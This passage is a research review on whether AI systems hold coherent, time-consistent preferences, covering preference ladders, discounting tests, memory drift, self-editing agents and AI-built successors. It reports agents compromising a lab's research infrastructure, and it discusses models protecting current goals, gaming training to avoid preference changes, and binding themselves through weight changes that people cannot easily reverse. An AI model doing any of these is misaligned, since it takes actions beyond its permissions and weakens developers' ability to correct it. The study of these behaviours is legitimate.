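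The utility model's fit improved steadily with capability, which Mazeika and colleagues measured by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Circular preferences appeared in fewer than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

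These trends fit the prediction that training removes incoherence, but training may not have worked the way the prediction assumes. Larger models had utilities that were coherent and similar to one another, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models learned them from overlapping text. A model could reproduce a fairly coherent ranking from human writing without ever losing anything by being incoherent.

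A good fit is also easier to achieve when the options never change. If a model always responds the same way to pleasant or alarming words, its choices will form a consistent ranking even if they depend little on what the outcomes involve.

### The same outcomes, made better or worse

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this by varying the outcomes. If a model prefers A to B, and A+ has more of whatever makes A attractive, the model should also prefer A+ to B. The researchers took outcomes from the earlier study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They revised some of these seven-step ladders by hand. A second model, GPT-5.5, checked that the steps were in the right order, and 100 ladders passed.

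Each model compared all seven versions of the outcome on each ladder with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per comparison. This gives 3,000 curves per model. A curve shows how often each version of an outcome beat one of the statements, and it passes if the win rate never falls as the outcome improves. Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of curves passed, ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%.

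The failures were mostly small, and most curves rose overall. If each of the six steps in a ladder had the same independent chance of going the right way, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that about 92% of steps did. The models also recognized the order of the steps, choosing the better of two versions of the same outcome 97.3% of the time when they saw both side by side. They failed to apply that order when they compared each version with something else.

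Ajayi and colleagues found no steady improvement with scale. GPT-5.4 mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0%, about the same as GPT-5.4 with reasoning on. Reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, made more difference than size within the GPT-5.4 family, but it didn't help every model.

| Model | Curves that passed, reasoning off | Curves that passed, reasoning on |
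|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The pass rate is an imperfect measure of coherence because a flat curve also passes: a model that rejects an outcome however good it becomes never shows a falling win rate. The curves for Claude Opus 4.6 were flat, and only about 60% of its comparisons showed a statistically reliable upward trend, against 77.2% on average. Its high score may come partly from ignoring the differences between steps. It also wrote the ladders, which could have given it an advantage. The lowest score, 10.1%, belongs to a version of GLM-4.5 that had not been trained as an assistant. The researchers scored it from its exact probabilities instead of 20 answers, so ties would be rare and tiny dips would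 count as failures.

These problems make comparisons between models less reliable, but they don't account for the reversals. GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning had a reversal in about a quarter of its curves. Pass rates also varied by subject. With reasoning off, the average was 68% for outcomes about life and species, but 38% for personal freedom and 40% for religion. With reasoning on, life and species rose to 89%, while personal freedom and religion barely changed, at 39% and 43%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data. If so, more training on the same data might not remove the inconsistency.

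### Preferences that do not act as incentives

A coherent ranking matters for behavior only if the model acts on it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models across religions, animal species, countries and policies. The utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices, and at least 88.9% in every case.

The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations as competition entries. They told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Each prompt had two versions, one with an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and one from the bottom third. A panel of three language models compared the two entries without seeing the promises.

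If the model's rankings guided its behavior, it should have written better entries for the outcomes it ranked highly. Its entries for those outcomes won 51.2% of the comparisons, indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear improvement.

| Difference between the two prompts | Win rate of the side expected to do better | Combinations with a clear improvement |
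|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| With or without an appeal to make an effort | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The appeal to effort worked, so the models could write better entries and the judges could tell. The models also responded to some promises. When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries written with no sponsor. This makes it less likely that they ignored the sponsor in other cases because they didn't believe in the prize.

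This result makes coherent answers weaker evidence of coherent action. Arguments that incoherent agents lose things they value assume that the agents' preferences influence what they do. If a ranking appears only when someone asks for it, its flaws don't hurt the model elsewhere, so training is unlikely to correct them and the model has little reason to. But Zhou and Ackerman tested only the quality of short pieces of writing, and a model might still act on its ranking when choosing between plans.

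In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) looked for trade-offs in a simple game. A model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. The prompt tells it to maximize its points, but also that picking 3 will have a bad consequence for the model, such as less computing power, more human oversight or deletion. The severity varies from 0 to 10. In a sixth version, picking 2 earns the model free time. The researchers ran each prompt 50 times at each severity, or 550 times per model and version.

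Of 48 combinations of model and category, 23 showed a statistically significant link between severity and choice. The researchers counted only five as meaningfully coherent, with choices that adapted to the severity or switched at a threshold, and found no trade-off in 26. (The introduction gives 8.3% as coherent, which would be four.) A model with no trade-off isn't necessarily incoherent, because the prompt defines the goal as maximizing points, and a model that always picks 3 does that. The experiment gives little evidence that models have a stable concern for their own condition, but it doesn't establish that their choices conflict.

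### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

*The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from January 2026, uses a different definition of coherence. It separates the errors a model makes every time from those that change between attempts. If the right answer to a question is 10, a model that always answers 13 has an average squared error of 9. So does a model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half.

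A model's average squared error equals its squared bias plus its variance. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers spread around that average. The first model has a squared bias of 9 and no variance, while the second has no bias and a variance of 9. The paper defines incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, so the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1.

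Across the paper's tasks and models, incoherence grew as models spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied by experiment, and in several settings the larger models were more incoherent. The paper concludes that when capable systems fail on long tasks, the failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Because incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, it can rise even as a model becomes more accurate and less erratic. If training reduces squared bias from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, total error falls from 10 to 2, but incoherence rises from 20% to 50%.

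The paper's use of "coherence" is also open to objection. In decision theory, the word refers to whether preferences fit together, whereas the paper measures whether errors repeat. A naive hyperbolic discounter that always plans on Monday to wait for the 30 and always takes the 16 on Tuesday breaks its plan every time, but its failures have no variance, so they are perfectly coherent by the paper's measure. An agent with one fixed goal that makes random errors in pursuing it would count as incoherent. The measure is useful for predicting whether a system will fail in the same way twice, but it can't detect time-inconsistency.

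### Discount rates that depend on the question

Studies of time preference usually ask models to choose between money now and more money later. Many fit the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + k × d), where d is the delay, and report the steepness k as a discount rate. *LLM economicus?* (2024) also applied this formula to language models.

Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum between $500 and $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that the model valued as much as $1,000 today. If that sum is $2,000 for a delay of 12 months, the model gives money a year away a weight of one half. GPT-4o's weights closely followed a hyperbolic curve and fitted an exponential one poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale while the exponential fit got worse. The researchers left out models whose answers formed no consistent curve.

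Mazeika and colleagues treat larger models' hyperbolic discounting as a sign that these models care about the distant future, because a hyperbolic curve flattens at long delays. But the study also suggests that larger models, while more coherent in their rankings at any one moment, discount in a way that could make them break their plans.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found that a model's discount rate can depend heavily on how researchers measure it. They first used a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. It gave a discount rate of k = 0.0025 per day for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and 0.0016 for the larger Qwen3-8B, compared with about 0.013 for people. At those rates, $100 in 100 days is worth $80 today to Qwen3-4B and about $43 to a person.

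They then raised or lowered the later sum in each question, up to 20 times the immediate sum, until the model changed its answer. If the model had a single discount rate, this test should have given about the same k as the questionnaire. For Qwen3-4B, the average k was 0.076, about 30 times higher than in the questionnaire, so the model seemed very patient there and impatient in this test. The values of k also varied widely between questions.

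Qwen3-4B was harder to persuade when asked to reason before answering. When it answered without reasoning, the researchers found a sum that changed its answer in 26 of the 27 questions. When it reasoned, they found one in only 10. It preferred $31 today to $620 in a week, explaining that immediate money gives access to needs or opportunities. A hyperbolic discounter would need a k above 2.7 per day to make that choice, more than a thousand times the rate from the questionnaire. In an earlier step, the model had rejected $85 in a week partly because of possible inflation. Reasoning made Qwen3-8B easier to persuade, raising the number of questions where its answer changed from 8 to 12. When told to act as a heroin user, Qwen3-4B sometimes wrote that it preferred the money today and then answered "later".

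Reasoning doesn't reliably make a model more consistent. It greatly improved GPT-5.4 nano's scores on the ladders but led a similar small model to repeat a bad argument. It can help a model apply a standard it already has, but it can also lead the model to defend its first impulse at greater length.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Some prompts stated a deadline of one, two or five years, which only the smaller sum could meet. Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and a few others chose correctly at least 95% of the time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 was right about half the time, because it nearly always picked whichever option came first. With no deadline, the order of the options affected even some capable models. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the larger sum every time when it came second, but only 23% of the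 time when it came first. Its overall rate of 62% therefore mostly reflects the order of the options rather than a mild preference for waiting. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 chose the larger sum at least 83% of the time in either order.

The researchers also looked inside Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 for the source of its choices. Much of the effect came from the upper half of the network, where the internal signals for different time horizons fell in order from seconds to centuries. Adding a fixed vector to these signals multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. A trained network can therefore contain something that corresponds to a time preference, and people can change it from outside. But this is not a discount formula that the model could read and edit, and the model's choices still followed the order of the options when it had a deadline to consider.

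Instructions can also change a discount rate. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave 12 models a list of choices, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked at which item they would first choose to wait. They then told the models to be "future-oriented" or "present-oriented", asked again, and compared the resulting discount factors. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok 3 mini, both reasoning models, came close to the largest possible difference of 0.33. GPT-4o sometimes shifted in the opposite direction to the instruction, and Grok 3 gave the same answer in every trial. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok 3 mini also became more patient in the role of a finance minister and less patient in a disaster scenario.

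Following such instructions is useful in an assistant, since its users have different goals. It also makes it harder to say whose time preference the study measured. If a user tells an assistant to be future-oriented on Monday and present-oriented on Tuesday, the assistant may drop Monday's plan, but this isn't time-inconsistency, because its instructions changed.

### Choices in one sitting and choices over time

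These discounting studies all question a model at a single moment, so they don't show what it would choose later. Suppose an agent ties its weights to fixed dates, as Miller and Yampolskiy propose, so that day t always has the weight 1/(1+t), counted from day 0. On day 0 it prefers 16 at once to 30 on day 1 (weighted values of 16 and 15), but 30 on day 11 to 16 on day 10 (2.5 and about 1.45). An ordinary hyperbolic discounter gives the same answers on day 0, so a researcher who fitted a curve to them would get the same hyperbola for both agents.

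On day 10 the ordinary hyperbolic discounter takes the 16, while the agent with fixed dates waits for the 30. A researcher has to ask again on day 10 to distinguish them.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) includes a test closer to this. One prompt offers a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one a little later, and another offers a similar choice with both rewards far in the future. A model counts as a hyperbolic discounter if it takes the smaller reward in the first and the larger in the second. But the prompts are separate, and the model never reaches the far date. The agent with fixed dates would count as a hyperbolic discounter even though it never breaks a plan.

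*EconEvals* (2025) offers models money now or later over several horizons and converts their choices into an annual interest rate. The researchers ask each question 20 times, half the time with the options reversed, and also score how reliably a single rate explains the answers. An exponential discounter would show the same rate over every horizon. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.0025 per day would show a rate of 88% over 30 days, 65% over one year and 34% over five years. Because all the choices start from the same day, a falling rate would be a good reason to look for reversals but would not itself be one.

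*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapts the marshmallow test, in which psychologists offered children one treat now or two if they waited. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take one marshmallow and stop, or keep waiting for two at the end. The researchers ran 84,540 trials with eight models and gave some agents an age, a craving for marshmallows or information about what other agents were doing.

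The researchers report that 17.6% of agents gave in, although their count of 14,025 is 16.6% of the trials. About 6.2% took the marshmallow at the first step. If those figures are right, the other agents gave in at an average rate of about 0.7% per later step. The models differed greatly, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accounting for 4,545 of the 13,780 failures that the researchers classified and GPT-4o mini for 15. The odds of giving in at any step were 8.65 times higher for an agent told to act as a child than for one told to act as an adult, so much of the impatience may come from agents playing their assigned roles. Requiring agents to question themselves before deciding raised the odds of giving in by 10%.

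Agents that wait and then give in seem to abandon their earlier choice, but hyperbolic discounting doesn't explain why. At every step the choice is between one marshmallow now and two at the end, and the end keeps getting closer. For any discount function that depends only on delay and gives less weight to longer delays, waiting becomes more attractive at each step. An agent that waited at the first step should therefore keep waiting, whether it discounts exponentially or hyperbolically. Giving in late must have another cause, such as randomness in how the model picks its words or the text that accumulates during the task. Agents that gave in late often mentioned fatigue, which the researchers attribute to patterns in human writing rather than to real exhaustion.

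A present-biased reversal can occur only if a smaller reward is initially in the future and later becomes available. The marshmallow is available from the start, so the experiment measures how steadily agents keep at a task. The researchers did not ask the agents to state a plan in advance or give them a way to make their choice binding. They used small or older models, so the failure rates are a poor guide to the leading systems of late 2026.

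Mazeika and colleagues came closer to the question of self-binding by measuring how much models liked hypothetical futures in which their own preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strongest preferences. They resemble Omohundro's agent, which protects its present goals, but they only ranked descriptions of futures. The researchers stress that the result doesn't show models resisting changes to their values.

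### A test for time-inconsistency

None of these studies combines the parts that a direct test needs: one agent, the same dated options offered early and again late, and a commitment option with a price. In the example of 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday, a tester could ask the agent on Monday which payment it prefers and, separately, which it expects to take. The tester would then offer to lock in the 30 for a fee, varying the fee to find the most the agent will pay. If the agent hasn't paid, the tester would offer the same choice again on Tuesday.

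| Agent | Preference on Monday | Expects to take | Most it would pay to lock in the 30 | Choice on Tuesday if not bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | the 30 | the 30 | 0 | the 30 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.5 | the 16 | the 16 | 0 | the 16 |
| Naive hyperbolic | the 30 | the 30 | 0 | the 16 |
| Sophisticated hyperbolic | the 30 | the 16 | 2 | the 16 |

The price matters because a language model might accept a free commitment only because its training text praises self-control. The tester could check for this by raising the Wednesday payment to 40. The sophisticated agent would then wait without a commitment, so it should pay nothing for one. If a model pays as much as before, it probably favors commitment in general and isn't predicting its own choices.

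The tester also has to separate systematic reversals from noise, since many models answer the same question differently on different attempts. Suppose an agent chooses the 30 with probability a on Monday and, independently, with probability b on Tuesday. It switches from the 30 to the 16 with probability a(1 − b), and from the 16 to the 30 with probability (1 − a)b. The difference between the two is a − b, and only this imbalance is evidence of a present bias. An agent that picks the 30 with a probability of 65% on both days will switch in each direction about 23% of the time, which shows no trend. If the probability falls from 80% to 50%, 40% of runs switch toward the 16 and 10% toward the 30.

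One pair of payments isn't enough to test a model for preference reversals, because a reversal appears only within a limited range of amounts. Take an agent that discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.0025 per day and chooses between $100 on some date and a larger sum 60 days later. Its preference a year ahead will differ from its preference on the day only if the larger sum is between about $108 and $115. Many models seem even more patient than this on the standard questionnaire, so their ranges would be narrower.

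Time also has to pass for the agent, and a prompt claiming that a day has gone by doesn't make that happen. The tester could place the offers within a long task, with one offer near the start and the payments due much later. The agent would need to keep its memory and instructions, or the one choosing later would arguably be a different agent. But a model that can see its earlier answer may repeat it just to match, so the tester should also run trials in which the agent has no record of its plan. If only the agents with a record keep their plans, the record is serving as a kind of commitment device.

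The hardest part of testing may be choosing rewards that matter to a model. Zhou and Ackerman found that outcomes a model ranked highly did not make it work harder, so its choices between imaginary payments may reveal little about its behavior. The tester could instead reward the agent with something it needs for its task, such as computing time. Instructing the agent to collect as many points as possible would also give the rewards a purpose, but it would imply weighting all dates equally, so the test would measure how well the agent follows that instruction.

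## Which of the two processes shapes AI systems now

A tester who offers the same dated payments twice can find out whether an AI system keeps its plans, but not how it came to keep them. An agent that learned in training to wait for the 30 and an agent that rewrote itself on Monday both wait on Tuesday. Three questions about the change tell them apart:

- Who proposes the change?
- Whose standard decides whether the change stays?
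- Does the system act because it foresees its own later choices?

A change counts as chosen coherence only if the agent proposes it, decides by its own standard whether to keep it, and makes it because it foresees what it would otherwise do. A coding agent can write a change to its own program, but a benchmark may determine whether the change is kept. A system that predicts it will drop a plan and reports this to its developers shows foresight, but the developers then decide which of its preferences the repair preserves. Ainslie's pigeons operate their own commitment device, but perhaps without foreseeing what they would otherwise do.

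Many changes in AI systems belong to neither process, because nobody makes them in order to produce coherence and they may not produce any. Small updates, each reasonable at the time, can add up to behavior that nobody intended, which is called drift. Self-binding differs from drift because the agent restricts its later choices on purpose.

| Case | Who proposes the change | Whose standard decides | Foresight of its own later choices | Result |
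|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic agent that rewrites itself (hypothetical) | The agent | The agent's | Yes | Chosen coherence |
| Training and fine-tuning | Developers and their algorithm | The developers' score | No evidence | Imposed coherence |
| Agents that manage their own memory | The agent | The agent's, or a score that trained it | No evidence | Drift, or imposed coherence |
| Agents that edit their self-description | The agent, when prompted | The agent's | Hints in one case | Drift |
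| Self-improving coding agents | The agent | Usually a benchmark's | No evidence | Imposed |
| Coding agents that edit their stated values | The agent | The agent's, with a score in view | No evidence | Drift |
| AI systems that help build successors | People and AI systems | People's | No evidence | Imposed |

A system could foresee its own choices without showing it, so a lack of evidence does not rule this out. A language model could also write about its own weaknesses only because people often write about theirs.

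### Training and fine-tuning

Any coherence that AI systems acquire in training is imposed, because the model doesn't propose the changes to its weights or decide which ones stay. Developers choose the tasks and the scoring, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the score. The model supplies the behavior that the algorithm evaluates.

Developers can also change the standard partway through training. OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment after its agents compromised its research infrastructure in July. It then began requiring stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. The post mentions no training meant to stop models from abandoning their plans. If training on long tasks does make models keep to their plans, as the argument from a fixed return suggests,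 that is a by-product of scoring whole runs.

A system that recognized it was in training could complicate this classification, because it could choose its behavior to keep the training algorithm from changing one of its preferences. The developers' score would still determine which adjustments were kept, but the system would be using foresight to influence what was rewarded.

### Agents that manage their own memory

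A model's weights usually stay fixed after release, but an agent built on the model can keep notes and instructions that affect its later behavior. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) divides such an agent into five layers: pretraining (the first and longest stage of training), later training that shapes its conduct, a written self-description, memory, and any changes the agent causes in its own weights.

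Tallam estimates how hard each layer is for people to govern with the formula g = μ × c × (1 − r)/(o + 0.05). Here μ is how often the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects other layers, r is how easily people can reverse a change, and o is how easily they can observe it. With guessed values used for illustration, the self-description changes most often but scores only 0.02, because people can read and restore it. Memory scores 0.61 and weight changes score 0.90. The formula also suggests that an agent could bind itself more firmly by changing its weights, which would be much harder to undo than a promise in a self-description that its later self can delete.

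Tallam then tested whether an agent returns to its old behavior when someone restores its old self-description. GPT-4.1 mini answered five difficult workplace questions, such as whether to release a security patch with incomplete data. The original self-description specified careful, bounded answers, and the edited one specified short, decisive answers. Some agents also built up memories from repeated interactions with users who rewarded speed and confidence. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers.

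| Condition | Self-description | Memory | Decisive style | Match with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Careful | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | Decisive | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited, with memory | Decisive | Gathered while decisive | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Restored | Careful | Gathered while decisive | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Restoring the self-description removed only 1.6 of the 5 points that the edit added, so 68% of the change remained. Tallam concludes that memory preserved the edited behavior after the visible instruction was gone.

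The agent may also have changed its behavior because it learned something new, which wouldn't be time-inconsistency. If its notes record that its users want quick, confident answers, it has a reason to give them, whatever its self-description recommends. The experiment didn't include an agent that met the same users under the careful self-description from the start. If that agent also scored about 5.4, the edit would have had no lasting effect.

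A second pilot used GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten tasks and measured how far each answer moved from the control answer in wording and in meaning. After the restoration, the answers were on average still about 80% as far from the control in meaning as before it. But this time every agent with a memory had the same 50 short technical questions and answers, written in advance. Nothing in the restored agent's prompt seems to have depended on the edit, so the remaining difference probably came from those 50 items. GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 575 characters after the restoration and 1,580 in the control, which would fit a model that was imitating short examples. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot can't distinguish a lasting effect of the edit from the effect of any change in context.

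In both experiments, the researcher wrote the edit and later reversed it. In the first, the agent decided only which interactions to store. So neither experiment shows self-binding, but the first suggests how an agent might do it. If notes can outweigh the current instructions, an agent could fill its memory with reasons to wait on Monday and might follow them on Tuesday. Tallam reports no agent that did this.

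Memory can also change an agent without anyone editing the agent. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of drift. In semantic drift, an agent distorts facts by repeatedly summarizing its notes, and in procedural drift, it keeps reinforcing a poor way of working. Suppose an agent writes a note to wait for the 30 unless the payment on Tuesday rises, and each new summary has a 95% chance of keeping the exception. After 20 summaries, the chance that the exception survives is 36%. Without it, the agent would stick to its plan more rigidly than it had intended, so drift can make behavior look more consistent while making it worse by the agent's original standard.

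Some developers train agents to manage memory instead of leaving it to written rules. Lam and colleagues' Memory-R1 treats adding, updating and deleting notes as actions and learns which ones raise the total reward. Its training objective discounts reward by a constant factor at each step, so its discount weights satisfy Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency. If the trained agent writes notes that help it finish long plans, the habit comes from the developers' reward, not from a rule the agent chose.

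An earlier method, Reflexion, comes closer to self-correction. After a failure, the agent explains what went wrong and stores the explanation for later attempts. But Reflexion's developers wrote the prompt for the explanation, and the agent can respond to a past mistake without predicting that it will abandon a plan.

Lam and colleagues propose a safeguard that checks each memory update for consistency before the agent can store it, but they report no experiment. The safeguard would make an agent's memory more coherent, but the standard for consistency would come from outside the agent.

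### Agents that edit who they are

In *MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), agents revised their own self-descriptions. Twenty-five agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, lived in a simulated desert with too little water. Each had a fixed original profile listing its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, and a current profile that it could rewrite. Both profiles appeared in its prompt at every step.

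The agents wrote the revisions to themselves, but could do so only when the program prompted them to reflect. Each agent scored the importance of every new memory from 1 to 10, and when the scores added up to a set threshold, the program asked the agent to consider whether its experiences had changed it. The prompt included a statement that most reflections change nothing. Out of 25 agents at each threshold, five revised themselves within 40 steps when the threshold was 40, two when it was 80, and one when it was 150.

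In an earlier pilot of nine runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries, 27 of them about self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." The prompts never mention self-deception, so the agents didn't copy the idea directly. Ng and colleagues warn against reading these boundaries as self-knowledge, because the prompt encourages each agent to compare two versions of itself and the model's training may favor this kind of moral language. They also grouped the boundaries by theme after seeing them, without independent raters.

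Hale, a self-interested water trader, came closest to self-binding. It died before reflecting in six of the nine runs, but in another it revised itself five times. It added, "I must acknowledge when I fail these boundaries, and track the pattern." Later it distinguished searching from appearing to search, and described itself as capable of self-deception.

In its note, Hale anticipates failure, which a naive agent doesn't do, and asks for a record, which could show a naive agent that it breaks its plans. But the note removes no options and adds no penalty, and the simulation doesn't enforce the boundaries that agents write, so Hale remained as free to break them as before. Hale also may not have broken a plan in the relevant sense. It completed no trades in that run, but a trade required two adjacent agents to submit exactly matching terms on the same step, which is difficult even for an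 agent that never changes its mind.

Ng and colleagues measured only changes to the text, so they can't say whether Hale behaved differently afterward. They could test for self-binding by letting an agent give up water to have the simulation enforce one of the agent's own boundaries. If the agent did this only for boundaries it would otherwise break, that would be evidence of foresight.

The other agents' revisions are better described as drift. Outside selection did little to shape them. Many agents died in the desert, but these deaths could not select for more consistent identities, because a dead agent's identity didn't pass to anyone else and every run began with the same 25 profiles.

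### Coding agents that improve themselves

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, is the clearest model of a program that chooses its own changes. As *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes it, the program rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite increases its expected utility. The program both proposes the rewrite and judges it by its own utility function. If it rewrote itself because it had proved that it would otherwise abandon a valuable plan, it would be choosing to act consistently over time.

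Proving that a change will improve a realistic program is very hard, so the self-modifying systems that researchers have built test their changes instead. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) introduced an agent that edits its own code to become better at coding. The system keeps an archive of agents, selects some as parents, lets them modify themselves and evaluates the results. The rules for maintaining the archive and selecting parents are fixed, and the agents can't edit them.

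An agent with this freedom might write an edit that helped it stick to long plans, but the edit would survive only if the fixed procedure favored the resulting agent. An edit that made the agent abandon plans could also survive if the tests were too short for this to hurt its performance. The agent's edits therefore play a role similar to mutations in evolution, except that they are far from random.

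Later systems let agents edit more of the process. *Hyperagents* (2026) addresses the problem that a fixed system for improving agents limits what they can become, while adding another system to improve the first only moves the problem up a level. It combines the agent that does the task and the agent that modifies it into one program, which can edit both parts. This makes the procedure for writing improvements editable, but the surrounding system still evaluates the new programs and adds them to an archive.

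*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two other approaches. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by measuring how productive whole lineages of agents are. This resembles foresight, because an agent with modest results may have excellent descendants, but the foresight is in the search procedure rather than the agent. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a software problem. Its edits are closer to an agent's own choices, although they serve the task it has been given.

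All these agents need some expectation of how a change will affect their work. An agent that writes a better search tool, for example, expects to use it. To bind itself, an agent must also predict that without the change it will later prefer something it now considers worse. It could make all its edits without ever predicting this.

In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) studied decisions that a benchmark leaves open. They gave Claude Opus 5 a task and a short statement of values, then let it improve a program over 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes. Only the saved code and notes carried over between sessions. In one statement, they favored openness to change and asked for bold transformations. In the opposite one, they favored conservation and asked the agent to reuse proven methods.

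The values affected both the programs and their scores. In a programming contest that required drawing a polygon around certain points, every program written under openness searched freely over the cells of a grid, while every program written under conservation kept a more restricted column-based method. The programs written under openness scored higher. When the agents played the number game 2048, the spread of average scores across values was 1.81 standard deviations if the agent could rewrite the whole program, but 0.70 if the main search engine was fixed. A score can therefore leave much of an agent's behavior undetermined, and that part may depend on written instructions.

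In the main experiment, the framework restored the original values before every session, so later sessions couldn't weaken them. This worked like a commitment device that the researchers operated. In a follow-up on the polygon task, the agents could revise their values and pass the new version to the next session.

| Starting values | Average score, values fixed | Average score, agent may revise |
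|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |

The gap between openness and conservation shrank from about 60,000 points to about 20,000. In a preliminary reading, most of the revised statements had become specific to the task, and they tended to grow to several times their original length. Liang and colleagues report no revision meant to hold later sessions to an earlier plan.

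Omohundro's argument predicts the opposite for an agent that regards its values as its own, since such an agent would protect the statement from revision. But Claude may have treated the statement as advice from its developers and improved it as it would any other instructions. Claude could also see a benchmark score during its sessions, which may have influenced its revisions even though the score didn't determine which ones were kept. The experiment shows that freedom to edit one's stated values doesn't by itself lead to self-binding, at least over 15 sessions with one model and one task.

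### AI systems that help build their successors

AI companies now use their models to do much of the work of developing new ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, warns that if systems could fully build their own successors, it would be much more important for people to be able to monitor them and shape their behavior. In September, the company reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind this figure.

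OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent labor for every eight-hour workday of human labor.

These figures mostly measure how much work agents do, rather than who decides what to keep. OpenAI says that people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Very little of the text its agents produce is high-level planning. Over the six months before the post, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Even if an agent writes most of the code for a new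 model, the model's behavior still has to satisfy the company's tests.

The same is true of research on alignment itself. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026), a trade-press report, describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on how to use a weaker AI model to train a stronger one. Progress was measured as the share of a performance gap that a method closed. Human researchers closed 23% of it in seven days, while the nine copies closed 97% in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of $18,000. The copies were given the task and its measure, and nothing in the result indicates that they were trying to shape their own later choices.

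In this kind of training, though, the stronger model learns from the weaker one, so the outside process that imposes coherence can be another AI system. If the weaker model's judgments reversed over time like the hyperbolic rater's, the stronger model could learn to make plans and break them.

Building a successor also differs from rewriting oneself, because a new model may have different weights, different training and no memory of the system that helped make it. Under the three questions, coherence would count as chosen only if the builder regarded the successor as continuing its own plans and designed it to carry them out for that reason. A system can improve a successor's score on a set task without doing this. OpenAI's post reports no attempt by a model to preserve its preferences in a successor or to make one more time-consistent, and Anthropic's percentage measures how much of the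 work Claude leads, regardless of the work's purpose.

### What would move a case to the other class

An agent that wanted to bind itself would need access to something its later self couldn't easily undo. A rule that the agent writes into its instructions in one session does little to bind it if it can delete the rule in the next. The rule would become a commitment device if the agent could ask the surrounding program to enforce it, or if the agent could change its own weights.

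Access to its own weights would not be enough to show that an agent chose its consistency. Tallam describes autopoietic closure, in which an agent's outputs become part of its training data. The agent might then become more coherent while losing contact with outside correction. If it was only reinforcing its own habits, that coherence would result from drift, not choice, unless the agent had selected the data to keep itself from breaking a plan.

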